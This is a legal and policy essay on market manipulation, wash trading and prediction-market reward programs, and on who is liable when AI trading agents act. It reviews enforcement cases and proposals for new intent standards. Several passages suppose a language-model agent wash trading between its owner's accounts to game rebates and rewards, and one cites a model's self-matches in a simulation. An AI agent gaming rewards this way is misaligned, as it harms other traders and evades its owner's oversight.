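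Michael Selig, who became chair of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) in December 2025, told a House committee on April 16, 2026, that the agency was upgrading its surveillance tools. "We will find you," he warned manipulators and insider traders in *Testimony Of CFTC Chairman Michael S. Selig* (2026). Under questioning, he said the agency would be "adequately staffed" under its latest budget request and credited AI and automation with making it more efficient. But the agency's inventory listed only three uses of AI, FedScoop reported, and some of the tools he described were general Microsoft office products.

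He was defending a budget request for $410 million and 650 staff, 14 more than before, according to Roll Call's *CFTC bucks trend, seeks more money from Congress and proposes fees* (2026). Coin Insider's *AI Helps CFTC Manage Crypto, Prediction Market Growth* reports that three of the new posts would go to enforcement, which would then have 108 staff, compared with 140 in 2025.

The Columbia study's method flagged most of the trading by roughly 175,000 wallets, a workload of about 1,600 wallets for each of those 108 people. The CFTC could pursue many of the wallets together, because a single cluster contained 109,142 of them. Four academics produced the list from public data, but finding the owners and proving a case takes more people, and often the cooperation of foreign exchanges.

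Enforcement director David Miller, whom Selig appointed in March, has named insider trading, manipulation and market abuse as the division's targets, according to a former SEC lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *CFTC’s Ex-Leaders Doubt It Can Juggle Crypto, Prediction Markets*. She added that the division's results will depend on its resources. Wash trading fits those targets better than collecting rewards on useless orders, which mainly harms the venue that wrote the rule.

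By October, Selig was saying that the CFTC was building AI to police markets, Law360 reported in *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*. He also promised a "grounded" approach to agents that trade or handle money and asked the industry for advice, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*.

### Surveillance by the exchanges

Most surveillance of event contracts therefore falls to the exchanges, which have the best records but also a conflict of interest, because high volume attracts customers. Polymarket's home page ranks markets by the past day's volume unless the user changes the setting. Polymarket has blocked trades within a single wallet since April 2023, but nearly all the volume that Sirolly and colleagues flagged came later, from people using several wallets. The researchers couldn't tell whether flagged trading fell in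 mid-2025 because enforcement improved or because wash traders had learned to avoid the flagged pattern.

Kalshi knows its customers' names, which makes common ownership easier to find. But outsiders can't check its work in the same way, because it doesn't publish which account made each trade. Crypto News Australia's *Study Finds One-Quarter of Polymarket Trading May Be Artificial* notes that researchers couldn't apply the Columbia method to Kalshi. The lack of public account data also kept outsiders from settling the dispute over Kalshi's ether perpetual futures.

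An exchange could let outsiders check for wash trading by publishing its trades with a random code in place of each customer's name. Someone might still recognize a large trader from their trading pattern, so the exchange would probably have to delay publication or give the data only to approved researchers. A simpler step is to rely less on volume and, as Sirolly and colleagues suggest, more on open interest, the value of contracts that traders currently hold. A wash trader can use the same $1,000 to generate volume a hundred times a day, but must tie up another $1,000 to raise open interest by that amount.

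## Where the law separates exploiting a rule from manipulation

Most US rules against market abuse depend partly on what the trader meant to do, while European rules put more weight on what the trade did to the market, so proof that one person owned both accounts in a trade doesn't settle whether it was illegal. The difference matters for trading agents because an owner can ask an agent for profit without having any particular trade in mind.

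### The legal tests

Two US statutes ban wash sales. The Commodity Exchange Act, which covers futures and other derivatives that the CFTC oversees, doesn't define them, so the CFTC and the courts have supplied a test. Under that test, a wash sale requires that the trader bought and sold the same contract at the same or a similar price and intended to avoid a genuine position in the market. The Securities Exchange Act, which covers shares and stock options, forbids trades that leave the same person owning the asset if their purpose is to create a false appearance of active trading.

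A real accident is an excuse under both tests. FINRA generally treats trades between unrelated algorithms at the same firm as genuine, but firms must try to prevent repeated self-trades by a single algorithm or by related ones. Wanting only the rebate is a much weaker excuse. Gu lost his case even though he testified that he meant to trade against himself only to collect rebates.

Price manipulation is harder to prove. Under the CFTC's older rule, the agency must show that:

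1. the trader was able to influence the price;
2. the price was artificial, meaning that it did not reflect legitimate supply and demand;
3. the trader caused the artificial price;
4. the trader specifically intended to cause it.

Attempted manipulation requires intent to manipulate and some action toward that goal, but not success. Most disputes concern the word "artificial," because every purchase adds to demand and every large purchase moves the price.

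The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added a broader, fraud-based ban on manipulative or deceptive schemes. Under this ban, the CFTC doesn't need to prove an artificial price, and it can prove recklessness instead of full intent. A reckless trader ignores a danger so obvious that it is hard to believe they didn't see it. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees US wholesale electricity markets, has a similar rule. Prosecutors can also charge wire fraud, which applies in any market but requires an intentional scheme to obtain money or property by deception.

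Under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, a trade or order can count as manipulation without proof of intent if it is likely to give a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price, or to fix a price at an abnormal level. It does not count if the trader shows that they had legitimate reasons and followed a practice the local regulator accepts. The regulation specifically mentions orders placed by algorithms. EU law also requires member states to treat manipulation as a crime, but only when it is intentional and serious. The EU has applied a similar effect-based test to crypto trading since December 2024.

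### "The rules allowed it"

People accused of exploiting a payment or settlement rule often give some version of this argument:

1. The venue published the rule, or the code, that decides who gets paid.
2. The trader met its terms.
3. The trader deceived nobody, because the trades were real and anyone could read the rule.
4. No other rule or law barred the trades.
5. The trades were therefore lawful.

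Regulators seldom dispute that the trader met the payment terms. They usually argue that the trades misled someone, or that a general ban on manipulation applied in addition to the venue's own rules. Cases from electricity, futures and crypto show how well each argument works.

### JPMorgan and make-whole payments

A grid operator sometimes needs a power plant to run even though the day's electricity prices won't cover the plant's costs, so it adds a make-whole payment to cover the shortfall. Suppose an old plant costs $80,000 to run for a day and its electricity sells for $60,000, so it should stay off. California let owners register some costs at up to twice a calculated estimate. If the owner registers $160,000 and gets the plant selected by bidding very low, the operator adds $100,000 to the $60,000 of sales. The owner makes $80,000 on a plant that would have lost $20,000 from electricity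 sales alone.

The figures are invented, but FERC accused a JPMorgan unit of making money in much this way in California and the Midwest. FERC's investigators said the unit used 12 bidding strategies between September 2010 and November 2012 for plants that were usually unprofitable at market prices. Troutman's *JPMorgan Settles FERC Manipulation Allegations for $410 Million* (2013) lists bids below zero, several schemes to collect high payments while a plant changed its output, and false information about the plants.

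FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) ended the case in July 2013. JPMorgan agreed to pay a $285 million penalty and give up $125 million in profits. The unit admitted the facts set out in the agreement but neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to VCPost's *FERC fines J.P. Morgan Ventures Energy Corporation USD 410 million* (2013). Because the case settled, no court decided whether the bids were manipulation. The alleged false information also makes the case a poor test of the defense, because a trader who lies to a venue hasn't simply followed its rules.

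Eight weeks earlier, FERC had addressed part of the same problem by conditionally allowing California's grid operator to recover overpayments from certain power sellers, including JPMorgan, because the formula for make-whole payments had been flawed. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Grants CAISO's Request for Declaratory Order* (2013) put the expected total at $52 million for the period from April 2009 to March 2011. The order corrected the sellers' bills without punishing them, so FERC didn't need to prove that any of them had exploited the flaw on purpose.

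### Powhatan, Alan Chen and trades that canceled out

In the summer of 2010, Alan Chen found a way to collect credits from PJM, which runs the electricity grid in much of the eastern United States. He traded for his own companies and for Powhatan Energy Fund. PJM let traders bet on how the price gap between two places would change from the day-ahead market to the real-time market. It also charged more for power lost along its lines than the losses cost, and it returned the surplus as credits to grid users, including these traders, in proportion to the amount of power in their trades.

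Chen bet on the gap from one place to another and placed an equal bet in the opposite direction. Whatever one trade gained, the other lost. If each trade covers q megawatt-hours, the result is

profit = 2q × (credit − fees)

with the credit and fees measured per megawatt-hour. With invented figures of 1,000 megawatt-hours, a 90-cent credit and 70 cents in fees, each pair of trades earns $400, regardless of the price of electricity. Chen wasn't trading with himself, since PJM's market was on the other side of both trades. But like a wash trader, he took almost no market risk and made his money from a payment based on volume.

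In 2015, FERC ordered Powhatan, Chen and Chen's companies to pay about $34 million, most of it in penalties. They replied that they had traded openly, that PJM's rules awarded the credits and that nothing forbade the trades. They also had an unusually good argument that they lacked notice, because FERC had warned in an earlier order that sharing the surplus with such traders could lead them to trade just for the credits, but hadn't banned them from doing so. FERC read the same warning as notice that such trades served no proper purpose.

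No trial resolved the dispute. Chen and his companies settled in 2021, and Powhatan filed for bankruptcy in 2022. The closest a court came to deciding the question was in 2016, when a federal judge in Washington refused to dismiss a parallel case against City Power Marketing, which had made similar trades. The judge rejected the claim that openly placed trades can't be fraudulent, but decided only that FERC's allegations, if true, could amount to manipulation. City Power settled the following year.

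### DRW and the contract it understood better

The trading firm DRW won its case by showing that it had a good reason to pay the price it bid. It was bidding on a futures contract based on an interest-rate swap, in which one side pays a fixed rate and the other pays a rate that moves with the market. Each day, the side whose position had lost value paid cash, called margin, to the other side, which could invest it without paying interest on it.

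DRW noticed that this arrangement favored the side that gains when rates rise. Suppose that side receives $1 million when rates are 4 percent and pays $1 million when they are 1 percent. Over a year, investing the cash earns $40,000 in the first case, while borrowing it costs $10,000 in the second. The contract was therefore worth more to that side than an ordinary swap without this feature. DRW bought the contract and kept bidding above the rate on ordinary swaps.

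Few people traded the contract, so the exchange could set its daily settlement price from bids placed in a short window. DRW bid during that window, raising the settlement price and therefore the margin payments it received, as A&O Shearman's *CFTC Declines To Appeal Ruling* describes. The CFTC sued in 2013, alleging that DRW had made about $20 million from manipulation, according to Law360's *United States Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Wilson et al*.

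After a four-day trial without a jury, Judge Richard Sullivan ruled for DRW and its founder, Don Wilson, in November 2018, writing that "it is not illegal to be smarter than your counterparties in a swap transaction." He accepted that their trading had moved the price in their favor but found no evidence that the new price was artificial, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *District Court Issues Significant Decision on Market Manipulation Standard*. The CFTC had compared the contract with ordinary swaps, but Sullivan concluded that the two were "economically distinguishable," as quoted in The National Law Review. Anyone could have accepted DRW's bids, and DRW would have been happy to buy more at those prices.

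The CFTC didn't appeal the ruling. Aitan Goelman, who led the agency's enforcement division at the time of the trial, wrote about it in *Decision in DRW Makes It Even Harder For The CFTC To Prove Up Manipulation*. According to Skadden (2018), the ruling conflicted with several CFTC settlements that had treated any trade meant to affect a settlement price as attempted manipulation, even if the trader also had a legitimate purpose.

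Lawyers differed on how broadly the ruling applies. Clifford Chance's *US court affirms economic realism and rejects CFTC bid* (2018) said the court's reasoning would probably also apply to the newer, fraud-based rule. Sullivan & Cromwell's *CFTC v. Wilson* (2018) called that unclear. The more cautious reading seems better, because the fraud-based rule doesn't require an artificial price, and the lack of one was central to DRW's victory.

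The ruling also gives little help to someone who buys Bitcoin to win a five-minute contract. DRW wanted to own the contract at the price it bid. A trader who buys Bitcoin and resells it seconds later at an expected loss has no such reason, and if the price falls straight back, that is some evidence that it was artificial. FERC brought a case of this kind against Barclays, accusing it of trading electricity at a loss to move an index that determined the value of the bank's other contracts. In 2013, FERC ordered Barclays and four of its traders to pay more than $487 million. They contested the order, and the case settled for $105 million in 2017.

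### Avraham Eisenberg and Mango Markets

Mango Markets was a crypto exchange run by code on a blockchain. Its customers could borrow against the current value of their positions, including profits they hadn't cashed in. On October 11, 2022, Avraham Eisenberg used two accounts to take both sides of a trade in more than 400 million perpetual futures on MNGO, Mango's own token. He then bought MNGO on other exchanges, whose prices Mango used to value the futures. The price rose more than tenfold within about half an hour, and each one-cent rise added more than $4 million to the value of one of his accounts.

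Eisenberg borrowed about $110 million of crypto against that account and left the position behind as collateral. The token's price soon collapsed. He later returned about $67 million under a deal with Mango's token holders and publicly called the operation a legal trading strategy.

A New York jury disagreed in April 2024 and convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. In May 2025, Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three convictions for different reasons. He vacated the two commodities convictions because Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico, which made New York the wrong place to bring those charges. The Justice Department could still consider retrying him on them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025).

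Only the wire fraud acquittal supports the idea that what Eisenberg did was allowed because the code allowed it. Judge Subramanian found no evidence that Eisenberg had told Mango anything false. Mango had no terms of service and didn't require users to promise repayment, and its code calculated the value of the collateral itself. The judge also rejected the prosecutors' argument that pressing the "borrow" button implied that the collateral had real value.

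Prosecutors appealed the acquittal in a brief dated December 22, 2025. According to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*, they argue that the word "borrow" implies repayment, and that Mango's user guide required borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral. They also compare Mango's code to the software a bank uses to approve loans. The comparison seriously challenges the acquittal, since a false loan application is still fraud when no person reads it. But a false application contains a false statement, and the judge found none here. The appeals court doesn't appear to have ruled yet.

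The acquittal also leaves Eisenberg's purchases on other exchanges open to challenge. According to WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025), the court looked at those trades' effect on the wider market and didn't treat Mango's design as relevant to them. A venue's code can define what its users agreed to, but people trading MNGO elsewhere hadn't agreed to Mango's terms.

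### The Peraire-Bueno brothers

In April 2023, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno gained about $25 million in 12 seconds from other people's trading bots. The bots looked for large purchases waiting to go onto the Ethereum blockchain, then tried to buy just before each one and sell just after, at the higher price it caused. The brothers placed such purchases as bait. A bug in widely used software let them see the bots' planned trades early and reorder the trades, so the bots bought tokens from the brothers and couldn't resell them.

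The brothers' first trial ended in November 2025 with a deadlocked jury. On November 16, 2026, Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted them of wire fraud and related charges. She found that they had misrepresented nothing and had not traded on "a regulated market with rules prohibiting this conduct," according to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*. She added that the question wasn't whether the brothers had acted morally or committed some other crime.

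This acquittal is probably final, because the US Supreme Court held in 1977 that prosecutors can't appeal when a judge acquits someone after a jury has failed to agree. Eisenberg's case differs because his jury reached a verdict, which an appeals court could restore without another trial.

### What separates the outcomes

| Case | Real position or risk | False signal | Reason to trade apart from the payout | Result |
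|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | yes, the plants ran | alleged | little | $410 million settlement |
| Powhatan and Chen | almost none | alleged | none, according to FERC | penalties, but no trial |
| DRW | yes, anyone could accept its bids | none found | yes, it thought the contract was too cheap | won |
| Eisenberg | some, in the MNGO he bought | none found toward Mango, elsewhere undecided | none apparent | wire fraud acquittal under appeal |
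| Peraire-Bueno | little | none found | the bots' losses were the payout | acquitted |

The cases involve different laws, so comparing them is only a rough guide. The criminal cases required proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and the JPMorgan settlement reflects what each side was willing to risk as well as the evidence. DRW's victory is the most informative result because the CFTC lost after a full trial, even though it had to meet only the lower standard of proof in a civil case.

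A real position helps a trader most when the trader also has a reason to hold it. JPMorgan's plants produced real electricity and Eisenberg paid real money for MNGO, but neither fact explains why they traded as they did. DRW could point to an advantage in the contract itself. A useful check is whether the trader would still have wanted the trade under a different payment or settlement rule. DRW could say yes, but Chen's paired trades made no sense without the credits.

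This check can't be used alone to decide a case, however, because useful market makers would also fail it. Someone who posts orders on a quiet prediction market only to earn a liquidity reward would stop if the reward ended. But other traders can trade against those orders, which is what the venue is paying for. Regulators therefore also need to ask whether the trading delivered something real or only appeared to.

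False signals matter most in the fraud cases. Both crypto acquittals on wire fraud charges depended on the lack of a false statement. Such a statement is harder to find when code pays automatically, because the trader may never have to claim anything. Under manipulation law, a court can instead consider how the trades misled other people in the market. Gaming that misleads nobody may violate neither fraud nor manipulation law. For example, an order that earns a reward at 4 a.m. and stays open to any taker sends no false signal, so the venue would have to change its reward formula or rely on its contract with the trader.

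Clear notice is the easiest of these factors for a venue to control. Mango had no terms of service, and Judge Clarke mentioned the lack of rules in the Ethereum case. Kalshi's clause against conduct inconsistent with a program's purpose gives it a much better basis for refusing payment. But a missing clause doesn't protect a trader in a regulated market, where the general bans on fraud and manipulation still apply. Powhatan's owners could fairly complain that FERC foresaw the trades and left the credits in place, and a court might have weighed that when setting a penalty.

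### An agent told only to make money

Suppose an owner connects an agent to two trading accounts, one personal and one belonging to the owner's company, and instructs it only to "maximize profit." The agent reads the fee schedules and begins trading between the accounts to collect rebates. Nobody planned these wash trades, but the agent made them to earn the rebates, so they aren't accidental in the way a trade caused by a forgotten order is.

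Under US law, manipulation depends on what a person or company intended, and a trading agent is neither. Even if the agent's written reasoning openly described a plan to manipulate the market, that wouldn't show that the owner knew about it. The outcome of a case could therefore depend on when the owner found out.

| Test | Owner never looked at the trades | Owner understood them and let them continue |
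|---|---|---|
| US wash-sale ban | hard to prove | strong case |
| US price manipulation | very hard to prove | possible, if the price was artificial and the owner wanted it to be |
| US fraud-based manipulation | possible, if the owner was reckless | strong case, if the trades deceived someone |
| EU rules, fines | possible from the effect alone | strong case |
| EU rules, crime | hard to prove | possible, if serious |

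US criminal law also treats some deliberate ignorance as knowledge. An owner who strongly suspects wash trading and avoids opening the trade log so as not to confirm it may be treated as if they knew. It is harder to convict an owner who never thinks about the question. Profit alone may not raise suspicion, but a statement showing thousands of trades, no change in position and a steady income from rebates should.

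Manipulation of Bitcoin's price would be harder to prove than a wash trade. To prove traditional price manipulation, the CFTC would have to show that someone specifically intended to create an artificial price. The owner wanted profit and may not have known that the agent traded Bitcoin at the end of each round. Spoofing is hard to prove for the same reason, since the ban requires an intent to cancel the orders. A learning system may cancel most of its orders only because doing so scored well in training.

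Intent is easier to prove with a fixed script because someone has to decide what it does. Michael Coscia, the first person convicted under the US spoofing ban, had asked a programmer for software that would work "like a decoy." The programmer testified at Coscia's trial in 2015, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2017. When an owner asks a language model only for profit, there is no comparable request to use as evidence.

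Singapore's highest court considered a related question in a 2020 civil case. B2C2, a trading firm, had written a script that used a default price of 10 bitcoin per ether when it lacked market data. After a fault at the exchange Quoine, the script sold ether at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, arguing that B2C2 must have known they were a mistake. The court looked at what the programmer knew when writing the script and up to the time of the trades. It found that the programmer had no such knowledge and ruled that Quoine had broken its contract by reversing the trades.

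That approach suits a program that always gives the same response to the same input. It would work poorly for a language model, whose developers know nothing about the particular market and whose owner may not foresee the trades. If a court looked only at what the developers and owner knew beforehand, it would find no guilty knowledge behind a harmful strategy that none of them anticipated. No US court appears to have decided a manipulation case in which a learning agent chose the strategy itself.

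### Proposals to change the intent tests

The smallest change would be to let recklessness satisfy the wash-sale and price-manipulation tests, as it already does for fraud-based manipulation. An owner who gave an agent several accounts and ignored alerts about self-matches could then be liable without having wanted wash trades. Warnings from brokers would make such cases easier to prove. For example, Robinhood's test agreement told users that the agent's orders might amount to prohibited trading, so they would struggle to claim they were unaware of the risk.

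Recklessness still requires an obvious danger. It may be obvious that an agent with two accounts could trade with itself, but much less obvious that it might push Bitcoin's price to profit on another contract. The standard could also favor owners who know little about markets, because fewer dangers are obvious to them.

Negligence avoids this problem because it depends on what a reasonably careful person would have done. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024) that the law should judge AI systems by objective standards of this kind, since the systems have no intentions. For a trading agent, reasonable care might include testing it in a simulated market, blocking self-matches across all the owner's accounts and checking its trades. CME's rule on wash trades is already partly objective, because it covers people who "reasonably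 should know" the purpose of the orders.

Yesha Yadav's *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets* (2016) argues that standards based on intent, negligence and strict liability all fit automated trading badly. Small errors are routine in complex software, and fast markets can magnify them, so even a careful firm may cause serious harm. Courts would also have to decide what care requires while the technology keeps changing. A casual customer with $500 can't test an agent the way a trading firm would, so a single standard of care could be too strict for the customer or too lenient for the firm.

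Liability by effect would also make care irrelevant. Britain used a form of it before the current EU regulation. In 2010, the English Court of Appeal held that Britain's civil market-abuse rules applied to Winterflood without proof that the firm had meant to mislead anyone. Winterflood, a market maker, had been fined £4 million over trades that had distorted a share price. Liability by effect gives owners a strong reason to control their agents, and investigators don't have to establish what anyone intended.

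But a test based only on effect would also cover accidents, such as Claude Sonnet's self-matches in TradeGauntlet. DRW might also have lost under such a test if a court had accepted ordinary swap rates as the normal price. Under the rule, someone still has to make hard judgments about which prices are abnormal and which signals are false.

Yavar Bathaee proposes a sliding scale as a compromise in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018). The usual intent tests would apply when people supervise an AI system closely and can understand its decisions, and would loosen as the system becomes more autonomous or harder to understand. Bathaee rejects strict liability partly because the threat of unpredictable damages could keep smaller firms from using AI. The sliding scale would give owners a reason to supervise their agents, but owners would have trouble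 predicting which standard a court would apply.

The California overpayments suggest a simpler approach, which is to separate repayment from punishment. If its terms clearly said so, a venue could take back any payment earned on self-matches or useless orders, whatever the owner intended. Fines and criminal charges would still require recklessness or intent. An owner whose agent made an honest mistake would lose only money they shouldn't have received. This approach works less well when the profit came from another trader at settlement, because the venue may have already paid it out. It also doesn't compensate people who traded at a distorted price.

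## Who is responsible for an agent's trades

Suppose a customer opens accounts at two brokers, connects one language-model agent to both, and tells it to earn as much as it can from an exchange's reward program. The exchange divides a pool of money among accounts by trading volume. The agent posts orders from one account and fills them from the other. Over four weeks it collects $9,000 in rewards and pays $4,000 in exchange fees and $2,000 in brokers' commissions. The customer ends up $3,000 ahead, while the exchange and the brokers take in $6,000 in fees and commissions.

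The customer didn't plan these wash trades, so there may be nobody to punish under US laws that require intent. But several parties had a chance to prevent the trades.

| Party | What it knew | What it could have done | What it had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | the instruction, both accounts and their statements | connect one account, require approval, read the trade log | avoid wash trading, though no clear standard says how closely to watch an agent |
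| Each broker | its own customer's orders and trades | reject or slow orders, freeze the account | screen orders and look for suspicious trading |
| Exchange | both sides of every trade, perhaps without the customer's name | refuse to pay, change the formula | police its market and keep an audit trail |
| Model's developer | the prompt and the agent's actions, if the model runs on its servers | train the model differently, close the customer's account | little that is specific to markets |

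The detailed rules depend on what the accounts trade. The SEC and FINRA oversee brokers that handle stocks and stock options, while the CFTC oversees exchanges and brokers for futures and event contracts.

### The customer

When software trades, a court has to decide whose knowledge counts. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) answers this in detail for a program that follows a fixed script. In April 2017 the crypto exchange Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update its own market-making program, which did about 98 percent of the exchange's market making. The program stopped receiving outside prices, and the order book thinned out. Quoine's system then calculated that two customers might not be able to repay ether they had borrowed, and it automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

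The best price left was B2C2's default of 10 bitcoin per ether. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin at the market rate, for about 3,093 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day.

The court asked whether B2C2's programmer had known that only someone making a mistake would accept such a price, and had set the price to profit from the mistake. It refused to consider what two human traders would have agreed to on an exchange floor, because neither side had chosen to trade that way. Later knowledge could also count if the programmer or whoever was running the software learned of a mistake before a trade and let the program continue in order to exploit it. The court would also treat deliberately ignoring the obvious as knowledge. B2C2's programmer had chosen the price mainly to keep the script working safely when the order book was empty, and learned of Quoine's fault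 only after the trades.

The Singapore court's approach to timing fits the example well, although Singapore's contract law doesn't determine guilt for wash trading in the United States. If the customer reads a statement after the first week that makes the wash trading obvious, ignorance might excuse that week's trades but not those of the next three weeks.

One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. According to *algorithmic contracts*, an article in the Singapore Law Review, he would have allowed a court to set the trades aside if a reasonable person aware of the circumstances would have found it obvious that something had gone fundamentally wrong. His test doesn't require anyone to have known about the problem while the software was running. In the example, it would probably cover the first week too, because anyone who looked at both accounts would have seen that the trades canceled out.

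In March 2021, the US CFTC settled *In the Matter of Coinbase Inc*, a case about two programs that Coinbase ran on its own exchange between 2015 and 2018. The Hedger bought and sold crypto so that Coinbase had enough for its brokerage customers. The Replicator copied orders from busy order books into quieter ones to make those markets more liquid. Both had a legitimate purpose, but they sometimes filled each other's orders.

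The CFTC found that Coinbase had recklessly included these self-matches in the prices and volumes it reported, which made the exchange look more liquid than it was. It didn't charge Coinbase with wash trading over them. Coinbase had disclosed that it traded on its exchange, but not that it used more than one trading program. The CFTC also held Coinbase responsible for an employee who had traded Litecoin with himself for six weeks in 2016. On one day, his trades made up 99 percent of the volume in that market. Coinbase agreed to pay $6.5 million without admitting or denying the findings.

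Coinbase was liable for the employee's trades whether or not its managers knew about them, because the Commodity Exchange Act makes employers responsible for what people do on the job. If the customer in the example had hired a human trader who knowingly made the same wash trades, the customer would probably be liable too. But the law refers to an "agent, or other person," which probably doesn't include software. Customers may therefore face less liability if they delegate trading to a model than if they hire a person, even though they may have less control over the model.

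There is a good argument for giving the customer the main duty to prevent wash trades. The customer chose the goal, connected both accounts and kept the profit, and is the only person certain to know that both accounts have the same owner. A professional trading firm could reasonably accept that duty. But someone who set up an agent in a phone app may not know what a wash trade is, and the threat of a penalty won't make them look for one. Making such a customer repay the reward is easier to justify than relying on them to prevent the trades.

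### The two brokers

Robinhood makes customers bear all the risk of the agents they connect. Lawyers writing on LexBlog read its disclosures as suggesting that the customer is responsible even for the agent's civil, regulatory or criminal violations. A contract can settle whether the broker or the customer bears a loss, but it can't release the broker from its duties to regulators or make the customer guilty of a crime that requires intent.

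The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers with direct access to a stock or options exchange to have controls that reject orders above preset credit limits and orders whose price or size looks like an error. They must also review trading afterward for signs of manipulation. Futures brokers have a similar duty to screen orders against risk limits.

These pre-trade controls work best against software that visibly malfunctions. The SEC's first case under the rule, in 2013, concerned Knight Capital, a trading firm that had lost more than $460 million when faulty code sent millions of orders in about 45 minutes. Every order in the example is small, sensibly priced and backed by enough money, so it passes all of these checks. A broker could also block self-matches, but each broker sees only one of the two orders.

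The market access rule may also place the duty on a firm that knows little about the customer. Retail brokers often send orders to a wholesale trading firm, as Robinhood did in the Gu case. If only the wholesaler has direct access to the exchange, the rule applies mainly to the wholesaler.

FINRA's broader supervision rule requires brokers to have a reasonable system for overseeing their business. FINRA's *GenAI*, a chapter of its 2026 oversight report, explains that FINRA's rules apply to AI as they do to other technology. It warns that agents may exceed the authority their users meant to give them and that the agents' decisions may be hard to trace. It suggests that brokers consider tracking what agents do, limiting their actions and deciding where a person should approve them. Ruppert's later post, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, says FINRA's members are beginning to explore agents, including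 some that execute trades. It adds that the post creates no new requirements.

FINRA's advice mostly concerns agents that brokers themselves develop or use. It fits Robinhood's built-in agent better than outside agents, whose prompts the broker can't see. But a broker can still supervise the accounts that outside agents trade in. It could look for those that trade heavily, end each day with almost no position and make most of their money from rewards, then ask the customers about accounts they hold elsewhere.

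Brokers know their customers' names and can freeze an account immediately. In the Gu case, two brokers froze accounts after two weeks, without any special rules about AI. Brokers also earn commissions from the trades, so it's reasonable to expect them to pay for some supervision. But an honest market maker's account can look much like an abusive one, and a customer who loses one account can open another, as Gu did. Interactive Brokers' requirement that customers approve at least ten trades wouldn't help much either, because a broker can't detect a customer's account at another firm from ten ordinary-looking trades.

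Brokers could reduce the risk with stricter limits on orders, but in the TradeGauntlet simulation such limits also reduced useful trading. Requiring brokers to investigate suspicious accounts would interfere less with honest customers than a low cap on everyone's orders.

### The exchange

The exchange has more control over the outcome than either broker. It wrote the reward formula, sees both orders and decides whether to pay. It could also have made the trades unprofitable by capping rewards at the fees paid, without identifying the customer.

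An exchange's legal duty to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation" mainly concerns how a contract settles. It could require the exchange to settle contracts using an average price or a more reliable source, but it wouldn't prevent the trades in the example, because the problem there is the reward program and the contract itself may be sound.

The CFTC is still working out how the listing duty applies to event contracts. It has asked the public how to judge whether a contract is readily susceptible to manipulation, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. In Staff Advisory 26-08, from 2026, CFTC staff warned that overly broad terms in sports contracts could make it harder for exchanges to follow the rules, according to Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts*. For example, a contract on whether any player leaves a match early might let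 a single player decide the payout. Staff also recommended that exchanges work with sports organizations, according to Morrison Foerster's *CFTC Issues Notable Prediction Markets Advisory and Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*. This could help because a league may notice suspicious conduct on the field that an exchange can't see in its trading records.

Exchanges also have a duty to police trading, including trades like those in the example. A&O Shearman's *CFTC Enforcement Advisory on Prediction Market Trading* describes a separate advisory in which the CFTC's enforcement staff reminded exchanges of their independent duty to keep audit trails, watch for abuse and enforce their rules. The staff listed wash sales among the practices the CFTC can pursue. Foley & Lardner's *CFTC enforcement brings another event contracts case* (2026) describes a case in which an exchange found the suspicious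 trading itself, investigated it and referred it to the CFTC.

To follow the CFTC staff's August letter on incentive programs, the exchange in the example would have to watch for accounts that repeatedly trade with each other and collect a large share of the pool. According to Larsen and colleagues, staff recommended real-time automated alerts, though exchanges may show that another method works. Where brokers or other intermediaries deliver the rewards, the exchange should keep enough control and records to check that these intermediaries follow the program's terms. The exchange therefore can't assume that the two brokers have checked their customers' trading.

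The main objection to relying on exchanges is that they benefit from the trades. In the example, the exchange earns $4,000 in fees and can advertise higher volume. Exchanges must minimize conflicts of interest, and Larsen and colleagues report that CFTC staff were especially concerned about programs that benefit a market maker affiliated with the exchange. But an exchange without such an affiliate still gains from fake volume. *CFTC Says Some Prediction Market Incentive Programs Are 'Substantially Deficient'* (O'Boyle, 2026) reported that staff also found some program filings "procedurally or substantively deficient," so not every exchange had done the required analysis before starting a program.

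The Coinbase order suggests one way to counter this conflict. If an exchange has strong evidence that trades are fake and still includes them in its published volume, it might be liable for reckless reporting. Coinbase wasn't registered with the CFTC, but the ban on false reports still applied to it. False volume can also spread beyond one exchange. Coinbase's data went to a popular crypto-price website and to firms that calculated bitcoin price indexes. Coinbase owned both trading programs, which made the case against it unusually easy in one respect. An exchange would have a better excuse if it couldn't tell who owned the two accounts.

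An exchange can't always fix a bad formula quickly either. According to Finance Magnates, a US derivatives exchange that makes a material change to a reward program must submit a new filing, which restarts a review of 10 business days. In the example, that could allow another two weeks of wash trading. The exchange needs terms that let it withhold suspicious payments in the meantime. But those terms should be specific, because Larsen and colleagues report that staff don't want exchanges to reserve the right to make material changes without a filing.

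Clear terms also matter for recovering money. Quoine's user agreement described filled orders as "irreversible." A notice elsewhere on its website said Quoine might cancel trades at abnormal prices, but the court found no contract term that allowed Quoine to reverse B2C2's trades.

Repayment also has to be fair. If the exchange takes back the whole $9,000 and keeps its fees, the customer loses $6,000 and the exchange makes $4,000 from trades it should have rejected. A better rule would require the exchange to refund its fees on those trades and give the recovered rewards to the other traders in the pool, whose shares the fake volume reduced. The exchange would then gain nothing from ignoring fake trades except temporary publicity from the higher volume.

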